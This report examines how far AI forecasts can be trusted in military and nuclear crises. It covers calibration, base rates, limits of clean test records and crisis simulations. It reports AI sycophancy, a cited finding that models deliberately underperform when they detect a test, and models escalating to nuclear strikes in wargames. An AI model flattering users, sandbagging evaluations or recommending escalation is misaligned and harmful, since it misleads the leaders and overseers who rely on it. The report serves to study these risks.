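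The contests justify treating the best AI forecasting systems as roughly equal to very good human forecasters on short-term public questions. These systems search for current news, combine several models and adjust the results, so they are not the same as a chatbot on a leader's phone. In November, Alexander estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these systems.

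Leaders also tend to ask conditional questions, such as what will happen if the navy boards the ship. The spring tournament used ordinary questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and a proper measurement was some months away.

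Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. A system might correctly forecast that war is more likely in years when a government orders a mobilisation. But governments mobilise when war already looks likely, so the forecast does not show whether mobilising makes war more likely. AI could help by forecasting many combinations of circumstances separately, which would take people far too long. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no study showing how well it works.

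### Geopolitics and extreme probabilities

There is little evidence on war and diplomacy. Nel's 300 questions included 83 about sport and six about world affairs. ForecastBench takes some questions from a database of armed conflict, but it mixes them with others about share prices and economic statistics, so parity overall could hide a weakness on wars.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on 660 cases of whether conflict in a given country would escalate. In one condition, the models had no outside information. In seven countries that the paper classes as under-covered, including Yemen, Somalia and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but it occurred in only 53. GPT-4o made the opposite error in Colombia, where it predicted none of the six escalations. Without fresh information, the models seem to have relied on each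 country's reputation and ignored what was happening in the particular month. Current systems with access to news should do much better, but the test shows that a model may fall back on reputation when a leader asks about a place with little reporting.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that models revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new evidence arrived. A model that did this in a crisis would give too much weight to its first estimate.

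Probabilities near 0% or 100% often matter most to a leader because they seem to settle a decision. Claude Opus 4.5, the best-calibrated model in Nel's test, seems mostly to have avoided GPT-5.2's misreading of the instruction. It gave 36 events a probability of about 5% on average, and 19% of them happened, so a leader who dismissed those risks would have been wrong almost four times as often as expected. It gave 20 events about 95%, and 70% of them happened. This overconfidence at both extremes is worrying, although the samples are small and newer models have replaced this one.

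Leaders also ask how bad something could get, and more capable models can be worse at answering. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the rising phase of simulated epidemics and asked for a range of future case numbers, including a high estimate that should have a 90% chance of exceeding the actual number. In each simulation, the authorities later intervened and cases fell. More capable models tended to make worse forecasts (a rank correlation of −0.62). When growth was linear and ended in the same kind of crash, more capable models tended to do better (+0.61).

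This happens because stronger models are better at detecting exponential growth and project it further. Their high estimates rise with the trend and end up extremely far from the outcome when the trend breaks. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, American house prices, hyperinflation and measles. Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but did not help with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, wrote that currency reform might end a Brazilian hyperinflation but followed the trend anyway. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

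Ordinary Brier scores do not show this failure. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on the full range of outcomes. For example, when the question is whether there will be more than 100,000 refugees, a system that predicts yes gets the same score even if it expects a billion. A good record of predicting whether a crisis will grow is therefore little guide to how well a system estimates how large it could become. These scores also may not carry over to catastrophes too rare to appear in them.

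### How training changes stated confidence

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that if raters prefer confident answers, training will raise the model's stated confidence whether or not its accuracy improves. Training that rewards only correct answers does not help either, because a wrong answer gets the same score at 55% confidence as at 99%.

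Developers can reward honest confidence directly. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model state the probability p that each of its answers was right. They gave it a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the real chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so stating the true probability gives the model the highest expected reward.

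Training cut the model's calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The share of its errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 89% to 4%. The model had learned more than to quote its average accuracy, because saying 36% every time would have given a worse Brier score of about 0.23.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from training a small reasoning model on mathematics with algebraically the same reward. The model's calibration error fell, but it became no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so it resembles System A. On a harder test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its confidence dropped by only 9.7%, which is another example of the hard-easy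 effect.

They trace the problem to how the models behaved before this training, when fewer than 5% of answers from the three models they examined carried a confidence below 50%. This kind of training can reinforce only what a model produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 30% has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right.

Their remedy is to first teach the model to use the whole probability scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target level. This improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across 16 tests and five training methods.

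Both studies used questions whose answers a computer could check immediately. A developer can generate thousands of mathematics problems overnight but not thousands of border crises, so this kind of training will probably improve stated probabilities least on the questions leaders care about most.

An agency can also correct a system's stated probabilities without retraining the system. If its 95% forecasts have come true 70% of the time, staff can treat the next 95% forecast as roughly 70%. Nel's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 would justify about that correction, but they rest on only 20 forecasts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The agency would need a few hundred saved forecasts on similar questions to get a much more precise estimate, and would have to collect new ones whenever it changed models.

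## What a good record does not prove about rare catastrophes

With a few hundred saved forecasts, staff can discover that events a system calls 95% likely happen only about 70% of the time. But that record is too small to check whether events it calls 1 in 10,000 really happen 1 time in 1,000, because at either rate the record would probably not contain a single one. A system can therefore build up an excellent record without ever facing the kind of rare event leaders care a great deal about, such as a surprise missile attack.

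### Thirty thousand clean tests

Suppose an agency runs n independent tests on a system and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. That value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but this does not show that the operation is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models.

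| Independent tests without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |

An agency that had run one test a day since the bombing of Hiroshima would still need about eight more months to reach the number of tests in the last row.

Kaur does not conclude that tests are useless. Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a set developers use to test chatbots. If the worrying failure rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is half that, this clean result shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of almost 14. If the worrying rate is 1 in 10,000 and the acceptable rate is still half the worrying one, the same result shifts the odds by less than 3%, because a model with the worrying rate would pass every test about 95% of the time. For failures this rare, one failure provides about 26 times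 as much evidence as a clean result.

Tests also have to be independent, but test questions often come from a few templates. If 1,000 questions come in groups of 25 variants, with a correlation of only 0.1 between results in the same group, they are worth about 290 independent questions. If an agency has an AI generate 30,000 simulated crises from a dozen scenarios, it has far fewer than 30,000 independent tests. Aviation engineers met a similar obstacle decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, concluded that testing could not establish the reliability life-critical software needs, because it would take an impractical amount of testing.

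The 3/n figure is an upper limit, so it is a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits as cautious estimates in later calculations can backfire. Suppose an old system has passed 3,000 tests without a failure and a new one has passed 300. The limits are 0.1% and 1%, so an agency that treats them as estimates will prefer the old system, even if it has good reasons to think the new one is better. It would do better to combine the test results with everything else it knows about the two systems.

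A count of errors also leaves out kinds of error that have not yet appeared in testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to put an upper limit on the chance that the next task will bring a new kind of failure. It builds on a 1953 method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to come. The paper's limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, whereas an ordinary 95% limit becomes unreliable if the developer checks it after every test and stops when the result is favourable. The paper tests the method on records of AI coding agents, where tasks are plentiful, but with only 40 past crises to test on, no method could bring the limit much below 7%.

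### A warning about missile fuelling

Imagine an AI system that watches a rival's missile bases and warns in any week when crews seem to be fuelling missiles for an attack. It flags 90% of weeks with real attack preparations and 2% of weeks without them, when crews may be fuelling for a drill. Real preparations occur in 1 week in 1,000, or about once in 19 years, while false alarms occur about once a year.

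Many people who receive a warning from this system would put the chance of an attack at about 90%. But in 100,000 periods there will be 100 real preparations, of which the system flags 90, and 99,900 innocent periods, of which it flags 1,998. Only 90 of its 2,088 warnings are true. Bayes' rule, which combines a base rate with new evidence, gives the same result:

P(attack | warning) = (0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 4.3%

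The warning is still valuable, since it raises the estimated chance of an attack 43-fold, to 4.3%. What a leader should do then depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting. When the system gives no warning, the estimated chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the system is right in 98% of periods, but a system that never gave a warning would be right in 99.9%.

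Doctors often make the same mistake with medical tests. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive on a single mammogram have it. Physicians asked for this figure often answer 80%.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, although human operators were in the loop. Coalition aircraft over Iraq far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a low rate of misidentification could mean that many of the apparent threats were friendly aircraft.

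How likely a warning is to be correct depends heavily on the base rate of attacks between major powers, which nobody can measure well. In the table, the fuelling system stays the same and only the frequency of real preparations changes.

| Real preparations occur in | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|
| 1 period in 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 period in 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 1 period in 100 | 31% |
| 1 period in 10 | 83% |

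In a tense month, the base rate may well be 1 in 100, and a leader would be right to take a warning much more seriously. But staff should settle the base rate before they see the warning. If an officer hears the alarm, decides that the situation must be tenser than it looked, and raises the base rate, they are counting the alarm as evidence twice.

Even if the system caught every real preparation, the chance that a warning is right would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms would help far more. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how rare they must be for tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence if released before trial. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the share of real cases flagged divided by the share of innocent cases flagged must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate.

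When 3% of defendants are later arrested for violence, a tool's detection rate has to be at least 32 times its false-alarm rate for a warning to be as likely right as wrong. Existing tools seem to manage a ratio between 2 and 6. The fuelling system's ratio is 45, but it needs 999. It could reach that by flagging only 1 innocent week in about 1,100 while still catching 90% of real preparations. By the rule of three, confirming a false-alarm rate that low would take about 64 years of innocent weeks without a warning.

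Recalibration does not remove this limit. Staff should relabel the system's "90%" as "4%" because the new number is accurate, but Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores does not make true warnings any easier to tell from false ones. The same limit applies to human analysts, so asking a colonel instead of the AI does not avoid it.

After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Brown expected "human safeguards" to keep them under control. China seems to put more hope in technology. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese interest in combining data from different kinds of sensors, and optimism that AI can tell real signals from false ones. AI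 may well do this better than older software, but it would have to be much better. Even if it cut the fuelling system's false alarms from 2% of innocent periods to 0.2%, there would still be more than two false warnings for every true one.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

An AI system can also give a tiny probability because its analysis contains a mistake. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable*, a calculated risk is really the risk on the condition that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is:

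P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a leader asks whether a cyberattack on an enemy's air defences could set off a nuclear response, and the AI puts the chance at 1 in a million. Suppose also that there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the AI has gone wrong in a way that makes the real risk 1 in 100. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is 11 in a million. About ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a mistake, so a more detailed simulation that lowered the AI's own estimate to 1 in a billion would still leave the total at about ten in a million. Halving the chance of a mistake would lower the total from 11 to six in a million.

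The 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake used in the example is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. The best models on ConfidenceBench got about one question in six wrong, although a quick quiz answer is not comparable to an analysis that several people have checked. If the chance of a serious mistake is 1 in 100, the total risk in the example rises to about 101 in a million.

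Experts have made such mistakes even when a great deal was at stake. In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York ran for five years before two researchers found a gap in the argument that it could not destroy the Earth. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. When the researchers corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower than before. A flawed analysis does not always mean there is a danger, so the formula also needs P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

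A mistake can generally make an estimate too high as easily as too low, as Ord and colleagues accept, but when the AI's estimate is 1 in a million, almost any other plausible value is higher. For the same reason, a leader should be less than 99.9999% sure of an attack if the AI is 99.9999% sure of it. The argument doesn't forbid every action just because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues point out that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. In a crisis, the risks of acting and waiting may not cancel out, but a leader should make the same allowance for error in the AI's estimate of the risk of waiting.

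Some estimates of tiny probabilities, such as the odds of winning a lottery, are trustworthy because they can be calculated from a known and simple mechanism. An enemy general's reaction to a cyberattack has no such mechanism, so its probability can't be calculated in the same way. Asking the AI how likely it is to be wrong doesn't solve this, since the same mistake may affect that answer. An independent analysis can reduce the remaining risk.

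### Peacetime tests and wartime decisions

The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the tests. A system that fails in every real nuclear crisis and nowhere else would pass 30,000 tests, or 30 million, if none of them involved a real nuclear crisis. Kaur argues more generally that a clean record places no limit on the error rate under other conditions unless there is some reason to think the conditions are alike. For chatbots, there is evidence that test conditions often differ from those of ordinary use. Kaur found that requests in two public safety benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' requests.

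Nuclear war is an extreme case because there is hardly any real-world data on it to train an AI on, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. But even familiar conditions can change suddenly. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that models which had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Retailers could see the failure in their daily sales, but a government whose warning system fails in its first real crisis may not find out until the missiles arrive.

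Probasco and colleagues compare military forecasts with weather forecasts. Meteorologists have enormous amounts of data, understand the physics and check their forecasts every day, but they can predict the weather reliably only about a week ahead. Uprisings have at most a few hundred precedents, and nobody can directly observe what people intend. Li and colleagues have extended their method to cases where test conditions differ from real ones, but only if the developer knows how they differ. Before a war, usually nobody knows this.

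A rival government may well try to mislead a warning system, a problem that weather forecasters do not face. Suppose the rival learns which signs of fuelling the system detects and hides them so well that it catches only 9% of real preparations instead of 90%. If the system then gives no warning, the chance of an attack falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,080, which is almost no reassurance. The rival could also stage fake fuelling. If this raised false alarms from 2% of innocent periods to 20%, the chance of an attack after a warning would fall from 4.3% to 0.4%, and officers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

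Years of accurate peacetime warnings do little to show that an AI would detect a real attack, because a rival has the strongest reason to hide its preparations when it plans to attack. The 90% detection rate may come from drills that nobody tried to hide. A developer also cannot assume that a model will act the same way in real use as in tests. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

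### The objection to calibrating trust

Benk and Sokol argued in October that calibrated trust is the wrong goal for many important decisions. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026), they imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The advice was accurate, but which path to take was the wrong question, because the hiker might have done better to turn back.

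Benk and Sokol argue that matching trust to reliability requires an "oracle" that can judge whether the AI's output was correct. It also requires a stable standard to judge by, although advice can change what a person wants. For example, a minister who asks an AI how to win a trade dispute may end up wanting to settle it instead. It also assumes that everyone already knows the options and the possible outcomes. Benk and Sokol call problems that meet these conditions "small-world" problems. Whether to go to war is a large-world problem, in which nobody can list all the options and consequences in advance. They note that Leonard Savage, who developed much of the modern theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to such cases.

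*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), written for the US Army War College, argues that measures of reliability help least when an AI proposes a military plan or assesses what an enemy intends. Soldiers can check whether an AI has correctly identified a tank, and engineers can retrain it if it hasn't. But a plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff suggests judging whether staff and AI together "fit" their environment, meaning that they notice what is relevant, produce plausible explanations, and revise them as feedback comes in. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI's value in nuclear strategy lies in mapping the ways a conflict could develop, and that prediction is the wrong benchmark.

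These criticisms are right about what calibration leaves out. In the case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot could have been right about the cargo without helping officials judge whether boarding was wise. A good forecasting record also does not show that an AI will think of an option a leader has overlooked, so staff should assess that ability separately.

But the alternatives do not remove the need for reliable probabilities. An AI can map a million ways a war might develop, and a leader still has to decide which are likely enough to prepare for. Pfaff's measures depend on feedback over repeated decisions, and Pfaff remarks that predators need to catch only enough of their prey to survive. That approach suits a headquarters that revises its plans every day, but a president deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike cannot learn from a first attempt. Pfaff also counts enemy intent among the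 "mysteries", which have no objectively correct answer. Often there is a correct answer, such as whether a general has ordered an attack, but nobody can check it in time to help the leader, even if historians may find the order in an archive 40 years later.

Large decisions also contain smaller questions that staff can check. Nobody can score an AI on whether a war was worth fighting, but staff can score its predictions about whether missile units will leave their bases this week, whether an ally will open its airspace, or whether a rival will announce a drill that explains the fuelling. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for catastrophic risks. If a risk model also predicts smaller, more common disasters, researchers can compare those predictions with what happens.

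The best reply to the objection is therefore to calibrate the AI on the nearest questions that staff can check, and to state how those questions differ from the leader's. A briefing on the fuelling system might report that the system had made 400 forecasts, each with about 80% confidence, on whether missile units would leave their bases, and that 310 had come true. It would add that all were made in peacetime, that none involved an order to attack, and that nobody knew how the system would perform against a rival that was hiding its preparations. Probasco and colleagues suggest wording that does part of this. A report that unrest followed in 90% of cases with the same indicators gives a commander more to question than a report of a 90% chance of an uprising.

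No formula shows how much to discount an AI's record when the questions it was tested on differ from the one a leader faces. Success on similar questions may not carry over. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models were better at yes-or-no questions but worse at estimating how large a crisis could become. Failure is easier to interpret. If a system cannot predict a rival's routine exercises, which are frequent and mostly unconcealed, a leader has little reason to believe its assessment of a secret order to attack.

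## How advice can be slanted

A system's estimates may scatter, some too high and some too low, or they may be biased in one direction, perhaps towards what the reader hopes or towards the use of force. Bias is usually more dangerous because staff can reduce scatter, but not bias, by asking the same question many times.

### Scatter and lean

Suppose the real chance that a rival will back down is 40%. The question mentions that the minister hopes it will, and the model's answers centre on 55%, with a standard deviation of 20 points from one run to the next. If staff average n independent answers, then:

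expected squared error = lean² + scatter²/n

Here the lean is 15 points and the scatter is 20.

| Answers averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points |
| 4 | 18 points |
| 25 | 15.5 points |
| 400 | 15 points |

The average hardly changes after 400 answers, so staff may feel sure of a figure that is still 15 points too high. Averaging answers from several models helps only if the models err in different directions, and models trained on much the same texts may err in the same direction.

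Inconsistent advice is a separate problem. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models by asking for recommendations in their own words. Each model's advice varied between runs by far more than a change of phrasing. It varied less when the question concerned one specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer sensible responses. Newer models have replaced all five, but an aide who asks only once still sees just one of a range of possible answers.

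### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

The usual explanation is training on human approval, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

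P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the training favours high scores.

Suppose a minister wrongly believes that an ally will join a blockade. Before this training, the model would agree 20% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, so it scores only 0.2 higher. With β at 5, the model agrees 41% of the time. With β at 10, it agrees 65% of the time, so the raters' slight preference has made agreement its usual answer.

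Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the effect depends on how often the model agreed before training. If the model had agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the same training would raise that to about seven in 1,000. Models that are confident of the facts are therefore fairly safe. But a model is rarely confident about what a foreign leader intends, and a rater who cannot check the answer can judge it by little except whether it sounds right.

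Sycophancy rises in this way only if answers that agree with the user score higher, but Shapira and colleagues found that this was common in their experiments. They also show that generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one can make sycophancy worse. Suppose 20% of a model's answers endorse the minister's mistake, but half of the top-scoring 10% do. A system that generates 20 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will endorse the mistake about 46% of the time.

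However, approval may not be the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training, including instruction training, in which a model imitates example answers, and later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the range of sycophancy scores across the three models.

| What the test counts | Before instruction training | After instruction training | Final model |
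|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user objects | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Flattering or sparing the user when giving personal advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the result may not apply to those systems. It is also compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which approval training increases sycophancy under certain conditions but not necessarily always. For a government buying a system, this means that a vendor's promise not to train on users' approval does not rule out sycophancy.

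The table also suggests that training made the models better at defending facts and more inclined to agree with the user's opinions. The earliest figures are the least reliable, because untrained models often wrote incoherent answers that the researchers had to discard. Still, an assessment that can't be verified is more like an opinion than a sum, so a leader should take little comfort from a model that defends correct arithmetic.

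Sycophancy is hard to measure because a model is often right to change its answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from proper updating on new evidence. If a minister tells the model that a satellite has just photographed the ally's fleet in port, the model has a reason to revise its forecast. The question "are you sure?" adds no evidence, yet an older study of ten models, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), found that this question alone reversed 46% of answers. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticise researchers for not testing whether people perceive it. A model's score on one test may therefore be a poor guide to its score on another.

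Training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy, according to the title of an April 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026). Models have also taken both sides of the same moral dispute, depending on who described it. Two ministers with opposite plans could each get the same chatbot's support before a meeting.

### The comparison with politicised intelligence

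Human analysts can also learn which conclusions are welcome. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes Shane Harris's report in *The Atlantic* on an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity. Since President Trump returned to office, significantly more employees have said they worry that political influence is undermining objective analysis. Some described pressure to reach preferred outcomes. The survey is voluntary and unpublished, and it is unclear how many people answered, so it is better evidence that the pressure exists than of how widespread it is. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that intelligence officers are learning from firings and revoked security clearances to stay quiet to keep their jobs.

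Slanted advice from human analysts resembles AI sycophancy because neither requires anyone to order a false answer. Analysts see which colleagues lose their posts, and AI developers reward the answers that raters like. In both cases, the advice drifts towards the conclusion people want to hear.

An analyst who softens a judgement for fear of losing a job usually remembers the original, and can tell an ombudsman, leave a note in the file, or explain it to a commission years later. A model has no such fear, and may have no suppressed judgement for anyone to recover. Frightened analysts also tend to say less, which an alert leader might notice, while a sycophantic model can produce pages of argument.

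A model's slant is in one respect easier to deal with than an analyst's, because staff can ask the model again without mentioning what the leader thinks, but they cannot make an analyst forget it. However, if a whole government uses one model, every office gets advice slanted the same way at once. An analyst under pressure can also word a question so that the model gives the answer the leader wants, then present that answer as the neutral output of a machine.

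### The wording of the question

Sycophancy depends partly on how the user phrases a request. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when a user asks a question instead of asserting a belief. Asking "Will the ally join the blockade?" is therefore safer than saying "The ally will join the blockade, so where should our ships go?"

Even language can slant advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and its rival could not retaliate. The models chose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times in each condition.

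When Alpha was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, the figures were 93% and 17%. Touchent then added a sentence to the English prompt telling the model to write its analysis in English. Although the prompt was already in English, the launch rate in the winning scenario rose from 40% to 93%. When the added sentence specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. A poor translation can't explain the difference between 93% and 37%, because the rest of the prompt was the same English text.

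Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language, so the effect is far from universal. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland and recorded more than 108,000 actions, treats its comparisons between languages as exploratory. It has firmer evidence that framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. Allied headquarters that give one model the same facts in different languages, or with different reminders about the law, may get different advice.

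A model that chooses from a list also cannot recommend what the list leaves out. Touchent's contest ended after the tenth round, so no answer could give diplomacy more time, although in a real crisis delay might be the best option. The order of the facts may matter as well. If models revise their forecasts too little, as Yuan and colleagues found, a report that mentions an enemy's mobilisation first and its offer of talks last could produce a more alarming forecast than the same facts in the opposite order.

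### Crisis simulations

Researchers have tested whether models lean towards force by having them run countries in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a single model ran all eight countries in each simulation for 14 simulated days. Each day, it chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times with each of five models, and did not tell the models that the crisis was a simulation.

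All five models escalated at first, even in the scenario that began without a conflict, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of its actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. For a version of GPT-4 without safety training, about 7% of actions were nuclear attacks. These models are now very old, and the study matters mainly as the starting point for later work.

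In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted. Its average escalation score fell by 57%, and its nuclear attacks stopped. Reducing the randomness in its word choice cut the score by up to 48%.

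The effect of randomness may come partly from the scoring. A peaceful action lowers the score by 2 and a nuclear attack raises it by 60, so random choices push the average up. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result is reassuring for an agency that controls its prompts carefully, but less so for a leader who doesn't know what the prompt contained, since a different 50 words could presumably push the advice the other way.

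The best-known recent experiment is reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

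Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that seemed cautious in tests without deadlines might give very different advice to a president with an hour to decide.

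The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a model that escalated may simply have been playing well. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the experiment, examines another rule, which allowed for accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Gemini deliberately chose the third.

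People escalate in such exercises too. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), six models and a group of people all tended to choose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the people were in the middle of the range. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

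Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might lean towards force. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn the threats without the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

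### Playing a leader and advising one

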